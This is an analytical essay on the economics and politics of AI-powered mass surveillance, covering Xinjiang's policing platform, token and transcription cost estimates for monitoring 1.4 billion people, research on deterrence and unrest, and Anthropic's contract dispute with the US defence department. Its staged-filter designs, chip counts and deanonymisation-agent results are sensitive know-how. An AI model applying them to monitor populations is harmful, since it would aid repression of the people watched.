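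The committee's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. These figures show that officials readily acted on the alerts, but they don't measure how accurate the alerts were.

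### Errors in the platform's records

The same bulletin lists the problems officials met when they followed up the alerts. Some people had moved away, some had phones that were not in their real names, and some were using someone else's identity documents. Some of the people on the lists were dead, and other people were using their papers. Even a unique identity number misidentifies someone who is carrying another person's card.

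Under the platform's rules, such a mismatch is itself a reason to investigate someone. This exposes innocent people to suspicion, such as a daughter who uses her father's phone, but it also gives everyone a reason to register their phones and cars correctly, which makes later joins more accurate. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had accused her mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. The mother then bought a SIM card with her son's identity card and used it to call her daughter abroad, and the authorities detained both mother and son.

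Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes similar cases from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials detained one person after someone else used that person's lost identity card. The platform flagged a woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. Better matching would not have helped the woman, because the platform had linked the calls to the right person and the error was in the rule that made such calls suspicious.

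Other rules treat people as suspects because of their relatives. For example, the app prompts officials to investigate the relatives of anyone whose phone and identity do not match. If that person has eight relatives, one wrong record can lead officials to investigate nine people. On the Aksu list, officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 200 people. About four in five of them were detained because a relative had shared banned material or been detained on such grounds.

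The officials also put false information into the system. One told Human Rights Watch that there were too many checks to carry out seriously. If the platform had lost track of a villager, officials asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. This may have saved some people from detention, but it also left unchecked explanations in the database.

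The platform may not have had access to records from the rest of China. When a person went off-grid, one explanation an official could choose was that they had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere would presumably have shown this already.

### Which parts need a language model

Nearly everything visible in the app is ordinary database work. Software can match identity numbers, compare dates and count accounts without understanding language. Narrow systems such as face recognition and number-plate readers can supply the identities at checkpoints. The Fellegi–Sunter method can link many records despite misspelt names.

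For data already in columns, a language model mainly saves the work of designing a special program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* by repeating the Netflix experiment with groups of 1,000 users. Given eight slightly altered ratings per user, the older method found over 98% of the users, and GPT-5 found 99% with only general instructions in plain language. With just two ratings, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method found 56–60%, and another language model, Claude 4.5, found 53%.

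General-purpose models make a larger difference when the clues aren't already in columns and there is no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and removed those in which people identified themselves directly. The agent identified ten people whose names the researchers could confirm from public sources. It inferred each person's work and habits from their searches, looked for someone who fitted, and then checked the details. A fixed set of database rules cannot do this for every kind of text.

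A language model could also correct some of the errors in a system like Xinjiang's. If an official has noted that a man lent his car to his brother for the harvest, the model can use the note to explain why someone other than the car's owner was buying fuel for it.

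## What it would cost to monitor everyone

A language model can read an official's note about a borrowed car for a small fraction of a cent, but a state that monitors everyone has to pay for billions of such readings every day. The estimates here are for a country of 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China or India. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they are listed with each calculation and readers can substitute their own.

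### Reading every word

Suppose first that the state already has everything people say as text. Then

daily cost = people × words per person × tokens per word × price per token

The psychologists Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl made the newest count of spoken words by sampling people's days with short recordings. They found an average of about 12,700 words a day, compared with 15,900 in a 2007 study, according to University of Arizona News' *Are we talking less?* UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* reports that the recordings cover more than 2,000 people between 2005 and 2019, and that the daily average fell by about 300 words each year. People may therefore talk even less today, and the average may differ between countries.

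An English word is about 4/3 of a token, so the country produces

1,400,000,000 × 12,700 × 4/3 ≈ 24 trillion tokens a day.

A state can download a cheap model and run it on its own machines, but the prices that hosting companies charge are a useful guide to the cost. Doubleword charges $0.05 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, if the work can wait a day (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*). Prices elsewhere fluctuate a lot. On one marketplace, the price of the same model fell from $0.13 on 3 December 2026 to $0.045 the next day (overfeed.news, *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%*, 2026). DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash, which also accepts images, costs $0.15 off-peak and $0.30 at peak hours (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). In October, the cheapest of 31 hosts charged $0.018 for V4.1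 Flash (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

| Model and terms | Price per million input tokens | Reading all speech for a day |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, cheapest host | $0.018 | $0.4 million |
| V4 Flash, overnight | $0.05 | $1.2 million |
| V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek off-peak | $0.15 | $3.6 million |
| V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek peak | $0.30 | $7.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5, a much more expensive model | $5 | $119 million |

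At the overnight price, reading everyone's speech would cost about $430 million a year, or 31 cents a person. The state would also pay for what the model writes. A 100-token note on each person would add only about $13,000 a day, but if the model reasoned at length and wrote as much as it read, the total cost would nearly triple.

Monitoring would cost more if the model also needed context from earlier conversations. Rereading each person's last 30 days of talk every day would cost about $36 million a day. The state could instead keep a 2,000-token summary of each person, which would add only 12% to the basic bill, but the model would then miss whatever the summary left out. Investigations could also be expensive. If the first reading flagged 1% of the population each day, and investigating each of them with an AI agent cost $2, about what the deanonymisation agents cost, the total would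 be $28 million a day.

Computing capacity on this scale already exists. Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) reports that China was processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026. Reading all speech would take less than 5% of that. A new data centre in Beijing can process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, so 17 like it could read everything. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 105 trillion a day. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) puts Google's monthly total two years earlier at 9.7 trillion, which is less than half of what people in this country say in a day.

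These totals measure capacity only roughly, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's figure mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use, but computing effort is the relevant quantity for this comparison.

Written messages are cheaper still to monitor because people type much less than they say. If everyone sent 21 messages a day, as users of Russia's Max do, and each had 15 tokens, reading them all would cost about $22,000 a day. The cost would stay that low only if the model read messages in large batches, because repeating a page of instructions for every message would cost far more than reading the messages.

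### Turning the speech into text

Transcription costs far more than reading the transcripts. At 150 words a minute, 12,700 words take about 1.4 hours to say, less than the two hours assumed earlier for human listeners, so the whole country produces almost 2 billion hours of speech a day.

Hosted versions of OpenAI's Whisper cost between $0.04 and $0.111 per hour of audio, according to the developer guide *Free Whisper API*. The French company Mistral charges $0.003 a minute, or $0.18 an hour, for its own speech recogniser, according to its *Voxtral Transcribe 2*. At these prices, transcribing everyone would cost between $79 million and $356 million a day. The lower figure is 67 times the cost of reading the resulting text at the overnight price.

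A state with its own computers could probably transcribe speech for less. If one chip costs $2 an hour to run and transcribes 400 hours of speech in that time, roughly the speed NVIDIA gives for Canary-Qwen, each hour of speech would cost half a cent to transcribe. The national bill would fall to about $10 million a day, which would still be the larger part of the cost of monitoring speech.

Human listeners would cost more than software at any of these prices. Listening to 2 billion hours a day would take about 247 million people working eight-hour shifts. At $10,000 each, they would cost $2.5 trillion a year, compared with $29 billion for software at 4 cents an hour. For East Germany's 16 million people, the software would cost about $330 million a year.

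These calculations assume that the state has a microphone near every conversation. If it recorded only telephone calls, it would have about 44 million hours a day to transcribe, assuming that people call as often as Max users do and that calls average five minutes. At 4 cents an hour, that would cost $1.8 million a day. A state can afford to transcribe every call long before it can afford to transcribe all speech, and calls are also the easiest speech to record.

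### Reading every camera

China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay on Schneier's website. Many of them are probably in shops and homes and have no connection to the police. But suppose that the state connects them all and has a vision-language model look at one frame a second from each. At 250 tokens a frame, that comes to

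600,000,000 × 86,400 × 250 ≈ 13 quadrillion tokens a day.

This is about 26 times the number of tokens China processed each day in June 2026. China is expected to process 100 quadrillion tokens in all of 2026, according to CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026), and the cameras would use that many in about eight days. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak price of $0.15 per million tokens, the bill would be $1.9 billion a day, or $710 billion a year. At the cheapest host's price, it would be $85 billion a year, if that host could handle the volume.

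The figure of 250 tokens per frame is a guess. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the price of an image depends on its dimensions, so a state can save money by shrinking each frame, but faces that were already small may then disappear. Sending 1,000 tokens per frame would keep more detail but quadruple the bill.

Growth in computing capacity will not soon make this cheap. JPMorgan predicts that China's token use will grow about 370-fold between 2025 and 2030, according to Xinhua. Even if it grew that much from its December 2025 level of about 125 trillion tokens a day, analyzing the cameras' footage would take more than a quarter of the total.

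### What a cheap first filter saves

Most frames show an empty corridor or the same parked cars as the frame before. Staged screening saves money by keeping them from the expensive model. The average cost per frame is then

cost per frame = a + sb

where a is the cost of the filter, b the cost of the model and s the share of frames that the filter passes on. With 250 tokens at $0.15 per million, b is $0.0000375. If the filter passes one frame in 1,000, the model's bill falls from $1.9 billion a day to $1.9 million.

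The filter still has to examine 52 trillion frames a day. Suppose it performs 10 billion arithmetic operations on each, enough for a small program that detects people and vehicles. On chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, the filter would cost about $0.7 million a day. The whole system would cost $2.7 million a day, or about $1 billion a year, compared with $710 billion without a filter.

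One frame in 1,000 is 86 frames a day from each camera, or 52 billion across the whole network, which is 37 for every inhabitant. If each person passed 37 cameras a day, that would be enough to record them once at each camera, but a single frame would often not show what they were doing. Sending the model ten frames for each sighting would raise its cost to $19 million a day.

The saving also depends on what the state wants to find. A filter for fire can discard nearly all footage, but a filter for political meetings has to send the model footage of every group of people talking, and a busy street contains such groups all day. If it sends one frame in 20, running the model costs $97 million a day. A stricter filter would save money but discard footage of some meetings.

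At the speed of ROC's software, a state would need about 100 million computers like the one in NIST's test to compare each of 52 billion faces a day with everyone in the country. If it used phone locations to narrow each search to 5,000 people, it would need fewer than 400. Faster search methods would narrow this gap, but knowing where everyone's phone is could still save a great deal of computing.

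### Storage and a forecast from 2011

Before language models, storage seemed the main technical limit on monitoring everyone. In *Recording Everything*, Villasenor (2011) predicted that within a few years, authoritarian governments would be able to record nearly everything said or done inside their borders. He argued that police who arrested an unknown demonstrator could then go back through years of that person's calls and journeys.

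Villasenor based his forecast on the price of hard disks, which had fallen tenfold about every four years, from $85,000 a gigabyte in 1984 to 5 cents in 2011. A year of one person's telephone calls took up about 3.3 gigabytes, so it cost 17 cents to store. Video was much more expensive. The Chinese city of Chongqing was installing up to 500,000 cameras. If each recorded 3 megabits a second, storing a year of their footage would have cost $300 million. He expected this to fall to $3 million by 2020.

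Disk prices fell far more slowly than that. At a rough current price of 2 cents a gigabyte, Chongqing's footage would still cost about $120 million a year, some forty times his forecast for 2020. He was nevertheless right about calls, because they were already so cheap to store. At the same price:

| What the state stores | Cost of disks |
|---|---|
| Everyone's location every five minutes, for a year | $28,000 |
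| Transcripts of all speech, for a year | $0.8 million |
| Audio of all telephone calls, at Villasenor's 3.3 gigabytes a person, for a year | $92 million |
| Audio of all speech, at 16 kilobits a second, for a year | $104 million |
| Video from 600 million cameras, for 30 days | $12 billion |
| Video from 600 million cameras, for a year | $142 billion |

Servers, electricity and spare copies might double or triple these sums. Even so, a state can afford to keep all its transcripts and audio for decades. It would probably delete most of its video after a few weeks and keep only the frames a filter selected.

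### Sensors, networks and chips

The estimates so far leave out the cost of getting the data to the computers. This cost is small for calls and messages, because people buy their own phones and the operators already carry the traffic. But a camera sending 3 megabits a second produces 32 gigabytes a day, and 600 million of them would send 1,800 terabits a second. If the first filter runs inside the camera, each camera can send just its 86 selected frames a day, or about 4 megabytes at 50 kilobytes a frame. The filter can therefore save even more on networks than on language models, though replacing old cameras that cannot run it would be expensive.

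A rough count of the chips needed helps check the prices. V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Doubleword, and performs about two operations with each parameter, so reading 24 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations a day. The table assumes the same chips as before, each using 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Task | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
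| Reading transcripts of all speech | 18,000 | 25 megawatts |
| Transcribing all speech | 206,000 | 290 megawatts |
| Filtering every camera frame | 15,000 | 21 megawatts |
| Reading one camera frame in 1,000 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| Reading every camera frame | 10 million | 14 gigawatts |

At $2 an hour each, 18,000 chips cost about $0.9 million a day. This is close to the $1.2 million cost of reading the transcripts at the overnight price, so that price is probably not just a temporary discount. The largest of these projects would need 14 gigawatts of electricity and 10 million advanced chips. China could supply the electricity, which is little more than 1% of its average consumption, but obtaining the chips would be much harder.

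The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. The controls can make every token more expensive, and they may force the police to compete with companies for computing time. But China reached 500 trillion tokens a day despite them. The controls could delay a plan to read every camera frame, but they are unlikely to prevent a government from using 5% of that capacity to read transcripts.

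Prices can also rise. After a two-year price war, the average price of Chinese model services nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). A doubling would add little to the cost of reading messages, but it would add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the cost of reading every video frame.

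### Bostrom's freedom tag

Fixed cameras and telephones miss much of private life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a device that would record it when he asked how a society could survive if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. In his scenario, everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them.

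Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 a person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. He uses the $140 to illustrate what would be affordable and does not derive it from the price of parts or computing. He also acknowledges that such a system could protect despotic regimes from rebellion.

The prices above can be used to test the figure. Suppose the tag costs $100, lasts three years and is worn for 16 hours a day, and mobile data costs 1 cent a gigabyte. The other inputs are the same as for the street cameras and for speech, with one camera view, transcripts read overnight and disks that last five years.

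| Yearly cost per person | Tag uploads everything | Tag uploads speech and one frame in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The tag | $33 | $33 |
| Mobile data | $79 | under $1 |
| Reading the frames | $788 | $1 |
| Transcribing the wearer's speech | $21 | $21 |
| Reading the transcripts | under $1 | under $1 |
| Storing video for 30 days | $3 | under $1 |
| Total | about $920 | about $55 |

Bostrom's tag, with AI interpreting everything, would cost more than six times his figure of $140. Even at the cheapest host's price for V4.1 Flash, it would cost about $230. A tag that filtered its own video would fit within $140 and leave some money for a better chip and battery. But the AI would closely examine only 58 frames a day, so it could miss someone building a bomb in the minutes between them. These totals exclude the cost of the officers. Reading the transcripts overnight would also be too slow to stop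 an attack already under way.

The cheaper version may be good enough for a totalitarian state. The tag would record conversations that phones and street cameras miss, such as two friends talking in a kitchen, and the state would not need to understand them immediately. Monitoring 1.4 billion people this way would cost about $77 billion a year.

### Comparison with a security budget

The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that China spent about 1.24 trillion yuan, or roughly $190 billion, on domestic security in 2017. The next table gives the yearly computing costs of monitoring 1.4 billion people. Its ranges are based on the prices above, which are $0.018 to $0.30 per million tokens and $0.005 to $0.18 per hour of audio.

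| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all messages | $3 million | $8 million | $48 million |
| Transcribing all telephone calls | $80 million | $640 million | $2.9 billion |
| Reading transcripts of all speech | $160 million | $430 million | $2.6 billion |
| Transcribing all speech | $3.6 billion | $29 billion | $130 billion |
| Cameras, with a filter passing one frame in 1,000 | $350 million | $970 million | $1.7 billion |
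| Cameras, every frame | $85 billion | $710 billion | $1.4 trillion |

At the middle prices, reading all messages, transcribing all calls and screening every camera with a filter would together cost about $1.6 billion a year, less than 1% of that budget. Transcribing all speech would cost about 15% of it, not counting microphones. Reading every frame would cost nearly four times the budget.

The most uncertain input is the share of frames that the filter passes to the model. Token prices in the table vary by a factor of 17, but this share could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to nearly all, depending on what officials ask the system to find. Officials who want to know who attended a banned march can discard almost everything filmed on other streets and other days, but those looking for early signs of disloyalty cannot say in advance which frames are worthless.

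## How detection turns into control over people

Even a state that can afford to read every message controls people only if officials act on what the software finds, or if people change their behaviour because they expect officials to act. In Leipzig in 1989, East Germany's Stasi tapped nearly 250,000 calls in nine months, yet on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready, but their commanders let the march go ahead, and the one a week later was larger.

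### What a response needs

Acting on a detection requires someone who has permission to intervene and can reach the person in time. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes a simple case from China's Golden Shield Project, a police computer network that the central government approved in 2001. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices read identity cards. When a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing, a database look-up is enough to find the booking. The system then notifies the police in the petitioner's home area, who send officers to stop the journey. The officers have to arrive before the train leaves.

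Some responses to detection need no officers. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou wanted to keep out people who were protesting about frozen bank deposits. They turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. The city's own inquiry found that officials had done this to 1,317 people. Changing each code took a few keystrokes, whereas detaining that many people would have taken hundreds of police.

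A state can impose penalties of this kind on millions of people, but only in the parts of life that run through a computer, such as travel, payments and online accounts. It cannot use them to stop someone from walking to a square near their home. The Zhengzhou officials also caused a national scandal, and the city punished five of them.

### How fear extends a small police force

Most people never meet a police officer about their opinions, so a state relies on deterrence for the rest. Let c again be the share of forbidden conduct that the state's records capture and r the filter's recall, and let a be the share of correct alerts that officials act on. The chance that one forbidden remark leads to punishment is then

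c × r × a.

If the records capture a third of such remarks, the filter finds 90% of those, and officials act on 5% of the alerts, the chance that a remark leads to punishment is 1.5%. A perfect filter would raise it only to 1.7%, but acting on twice as many alerts would raise it to 3%. At 1.5% per remark, someone who makes one every week has a 54% chance of punishment within a year, if the risks are independent.

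However, people do not know c, r or a, so they judge the danger from rumours and from what has happened to others. A state can therefore frighten many people by publicising a few arrests. Surveillance deters people only if they know about it, and even then it may stop deterring them if they see their neighbours complain for years without consequences.

Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. Political activity may be easier to deter than everyday rule-breaking. Xu later ran experiments in China in which both digital and in-person surveillance deterred political participation, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). He found supporting evidence in a national survey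 and in the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He expects digital surveillance to spread quickly without much resistance because it intrudes less on people's lives.

### Face recognition and later protests

The best evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from Chinese police purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts for face recognition, and compared prefectures, the administrative level between province and county.

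Police buy more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most software might therefore also have the most protests, even if the software worked, so simply comparing places would be misleading.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether one happens in a given city. The weather does not depend on how much software the police already own. The researchers could therefore test whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the police had bought more face recognition. In simplified form, their main result is

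change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23s) × w

where w measures how far conditions favour unrest and s how far the police's stock of AI exceeds the average, with everything in standard deviations. With an average stock, a one-unit rise in w increases unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it increases unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

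Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities. But the estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police purchases also weren't random, and prefectures that bought a lot may have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested for some of these, including police hiring, and the result held.

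The study cannot distinguish the effect of police response from that of deterrence. Police may have recognised protesters and detained them before the next protest, or people may have stayed at home because they saw the cameras. The researchers also do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

### Arrests in place of payments

Better information can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Dictators use both repression and benefits to prevent uprisings. Xu argues that when they cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones, they spend on everyone, for example through welfare, to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone.

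A county of 500,000 people, about the Chinese average, might have 500 potential protest organisers. Giving every resident benefits worth 100 yuan would cost 50 million yuan. If detaining someone costs 20,000 yuan and a share q of those detained really are organisers, detaining all 500 organisers, along with the people detained by mistake, would cost 10 million ÷ q yuan. This is cheaper than the benefits if q is above 20%. A police force that ignores the anger caused by mistaken arrests can therefore switch to arrests long before its information is accurate.

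Xu tested the argument on about 2,860 counties. He compared counties in the roughly 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase of Golden Shield by 2005 with counties elsewhere. That phase consisted of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot areas received in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

| Outcome | Change relative to other counties |
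|---|---|
| Public security spending, first phase | 4–12% higher |
| Welfare spending, first phase | 31 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Agricultural spending, first phase | 10 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Known political detentions, second phase | 0.08–0.10 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds, second phase | 2.4% fewer |

Welfare spending still grew where the new system was in place, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the rise in security spending, so counties were not simply moving money to the police.

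The detention figures come from human rights organisations' lists, which contain only 4,531 usable cases over twelve years and must miss many others. By 2017 the pilot areas no longer had more detentions than other areas. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but his data cannot show which explanation is right.

The first-phase systems were mostly databases and keyword searches. If such crude tools were enough to shift spending from welfare to policing, surveillance can make citizens worse off even without accurate AI.

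### What informers cost East Germany

Surveillance by human informers does harm that outlasts the regime. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied whether places with more Stasi informers still differed after German reunification. The Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each Stasi district office ran its own network, and some recruited far more heavily than others. The central government in East Berlin set most other policy, which was the same on both sides.

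An increase of one standard deviation in informers per inhabitant (a little over a third of the average) lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, cut monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. Lichter and colleagues attribute much of the economic loss to lower education, which they link to the loss of trust.

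Some of the distrust may date from after 1989. Since 1992, Germans have been able to read their own Stasi files, and some have discovered that a friend or colleague informed on them. In either case, the damage came largely from betrayal by people they knew. Surveillance by cameras and language models involves no such betrayal, so it may do less harm of this kind. If so, it would cost a dictator less than informers, who damage the economy that funds the police.

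### Pei's case for organisation over technology

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on the Communist Party's organisation and on people, and that accounts of it give technology too much credit. The party has members in nearly every neighbourhood, workplace and university, and it can order all of them to help. Its political-legal committees coordinate the police, courts and other bodies. China controlled dissent effectively in the 1990s, before it had face recognition or a national camera network.

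Pei estimates from local yearbooks and police documents that China has up to 15 million informers. The upper figure is about one for every 93 people, close to the Stasi's ratio, although many of China's informers report little. He estimates that China has 60,000 to 100,000 specialist political police, or at most one for every 14,000 people, whereas the Stasi had one officer running informers for roughly every 1,300. Ordinary police stations and neighbourhood officials do much of the remaining work. This division of work also protects the party, because no single secret police force is powerful enough to threaten its leaders.

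Pei explains persuasively how China built the system, but most of his evidence predates capable language models, so it does not show how many of these people the party will need in future. Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This suggests that software had begun to replace some patrol work, though the figures cover only new hires.

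The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, describes much wider automation in *The Party's AI*, a December 2025 report. Police use AI to watch crowds and identify suspects. Prosecutors and judges have software that reads case files, drafts documents and recommends sentences, and some prisons use AI to monitor inmates. Chinese courts convict more than 99.9% of defendants, so software that drafts judgments mostly speeds up convictions that were already almost certain.

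That saving matters because the work of investigating and processing cases has limited how many people a state can punish. But ASPI relies heavily on official statements and purchasing documents, which are better evidence of what agencies have bought than of how well the technology works. China's Supreme People's Court also said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not replace them in deciding cases.

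*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes China as merging digital technology with grassroots organisations. People in the party's local network visit the homes that the software identifies. A government with the same software but no such network would have a long list of names and few people to act on it.

### The ruler's information problem

A ruler who punishes criticism has trouble finding out what people think, because frightened people are careful about what they say, and officials report good news when they would be blamed for bad news.

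Suppose 20% of a population privately opposes the government and half of these people say so where the state can record them. The state then hears criticism from 10% of the population. After a wave of arrests, only one opponent in ten still speaks openly, and the figure drops to 2%. It would also drop to 2% if opposition had fallen from 20% to 4% and half of the remaining opponents still spoke openly. Even a filter with perfect recall could not distinguish the two cases, because it would correctly report 2% in both.

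The political scientist Eddie Yang points out that fear also affects censorship models, because they learn from what people post, and frightened people post fewer of the examples most useful for training them.

Xu is more optimistic from the ruler's point of view. In his theory, digital surveillance solves the problem of finding determined opponents, because they leave traces when they organise. He accepts that repression may make people hide their views, which would worsen the problem later, but argues that a government can limit this by keeping its surveillance and most of its arrests secret. Secrecy also means that people are not frightened into silence, so a ruler has to choose between hearing honest opinions and discouraging people from expressing them.

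Better monitoring helps expose some kinds of concealment. A person can praise the president on the telephone every day and still visit a banned organiser every Thursday, but years of movements and payments are much harder to fake than a few opinions. Monitoring would help less with a population that has stopped believing in the government but has broken no rules.

AI surveillance could reduce the ruler's dependence on local officials. A central office that reads a town's messages directly does not have to rely on the mayor's report of whether people are content. But officials can still interfere wherever a person has to enter the data. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In Wuhan at the end of 2019, according to *The New York Times*, local health officials insisted on approving cases first,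 so hospitals did not enter the early ones. In Xinjiang, too, overworked officials recorded explanations they had not checked.

Better monitoring makes it easier to find people organising against the government, particularly if they don't know how much the government can see. It is much less useful for measuring support for the government, which becomes harder when people can tell they are being watched. Even a regime that can name every activist may not know how many people would join a march once it looked safe.

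### Insiders who refuse, leak or sell access

A surveillance system also gives power to the people who run it, and they do not always use it as the ruler wishes. In 2014, for example, 43 veterans and reservists of Israel's Unit 8200 announced they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected that the unit collected private information about innocent people and used it to pressure them into becoming informers. Others have leaked documents, as Edward Snowden did at the NSA.

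Insiders also sell access to private records. In Russia, police officers and telephone company employees have long done so on a black market known as *probiv*. These records include data on the state's own secret police. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat used phone and travel data from this market to identify the security service officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning.

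The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year and that they decide independently. With 12,500 case officers, about as many as ran the Stasi's informers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 71%.

With 500 people it is about 5%.

AI agents could greatly reduce the number of analysts a ruler needs, provided the underlying model does not refuse the work. An agent could take an alert, collect the person's records, check whether the account belongs to them, write a summary and draft an arrest order. Case officers do this work now, and each has to be willing to do it. Unlike an agent, an officer may tire of reading private letters or have a relative in the protest movement.

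But each remaining insider would be more dangerous. An administrator who controls the agents can see more than any case officer could, and someone who hijacks an agent may be able to copy its files or clear a friend's name. Agents also do not make arrests. In Leipzig the state depended on men with truncheons, and better case files would not have changed their commanders' minds. Automation will therefore reduce a ruler's dependence on the people who read and investigate sooner than on the people who use force.

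### Anthropic and the US defence department

A government that buys its AI from a company depends on another group of outsiders. In July 2025 the American developer Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Law in Action, the ban on domestic surveillance limited how agencies such as ICE and the FBI could use the model.

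In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth declared on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

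Amodei argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

American agencies can buy location records without a warrant, so the department's "lawful" uses of a model could include searching the movements of millions of Americans. A contract could ban such searches, but that would let a private company restrict what an elected government may lawfully do.

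Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Government lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

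On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

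The department could still get AI after the refusal. ABC News reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic. One company's refusal can delay a government and bring it publicity, but the government can still get the technology unless every capable supplier refuses.

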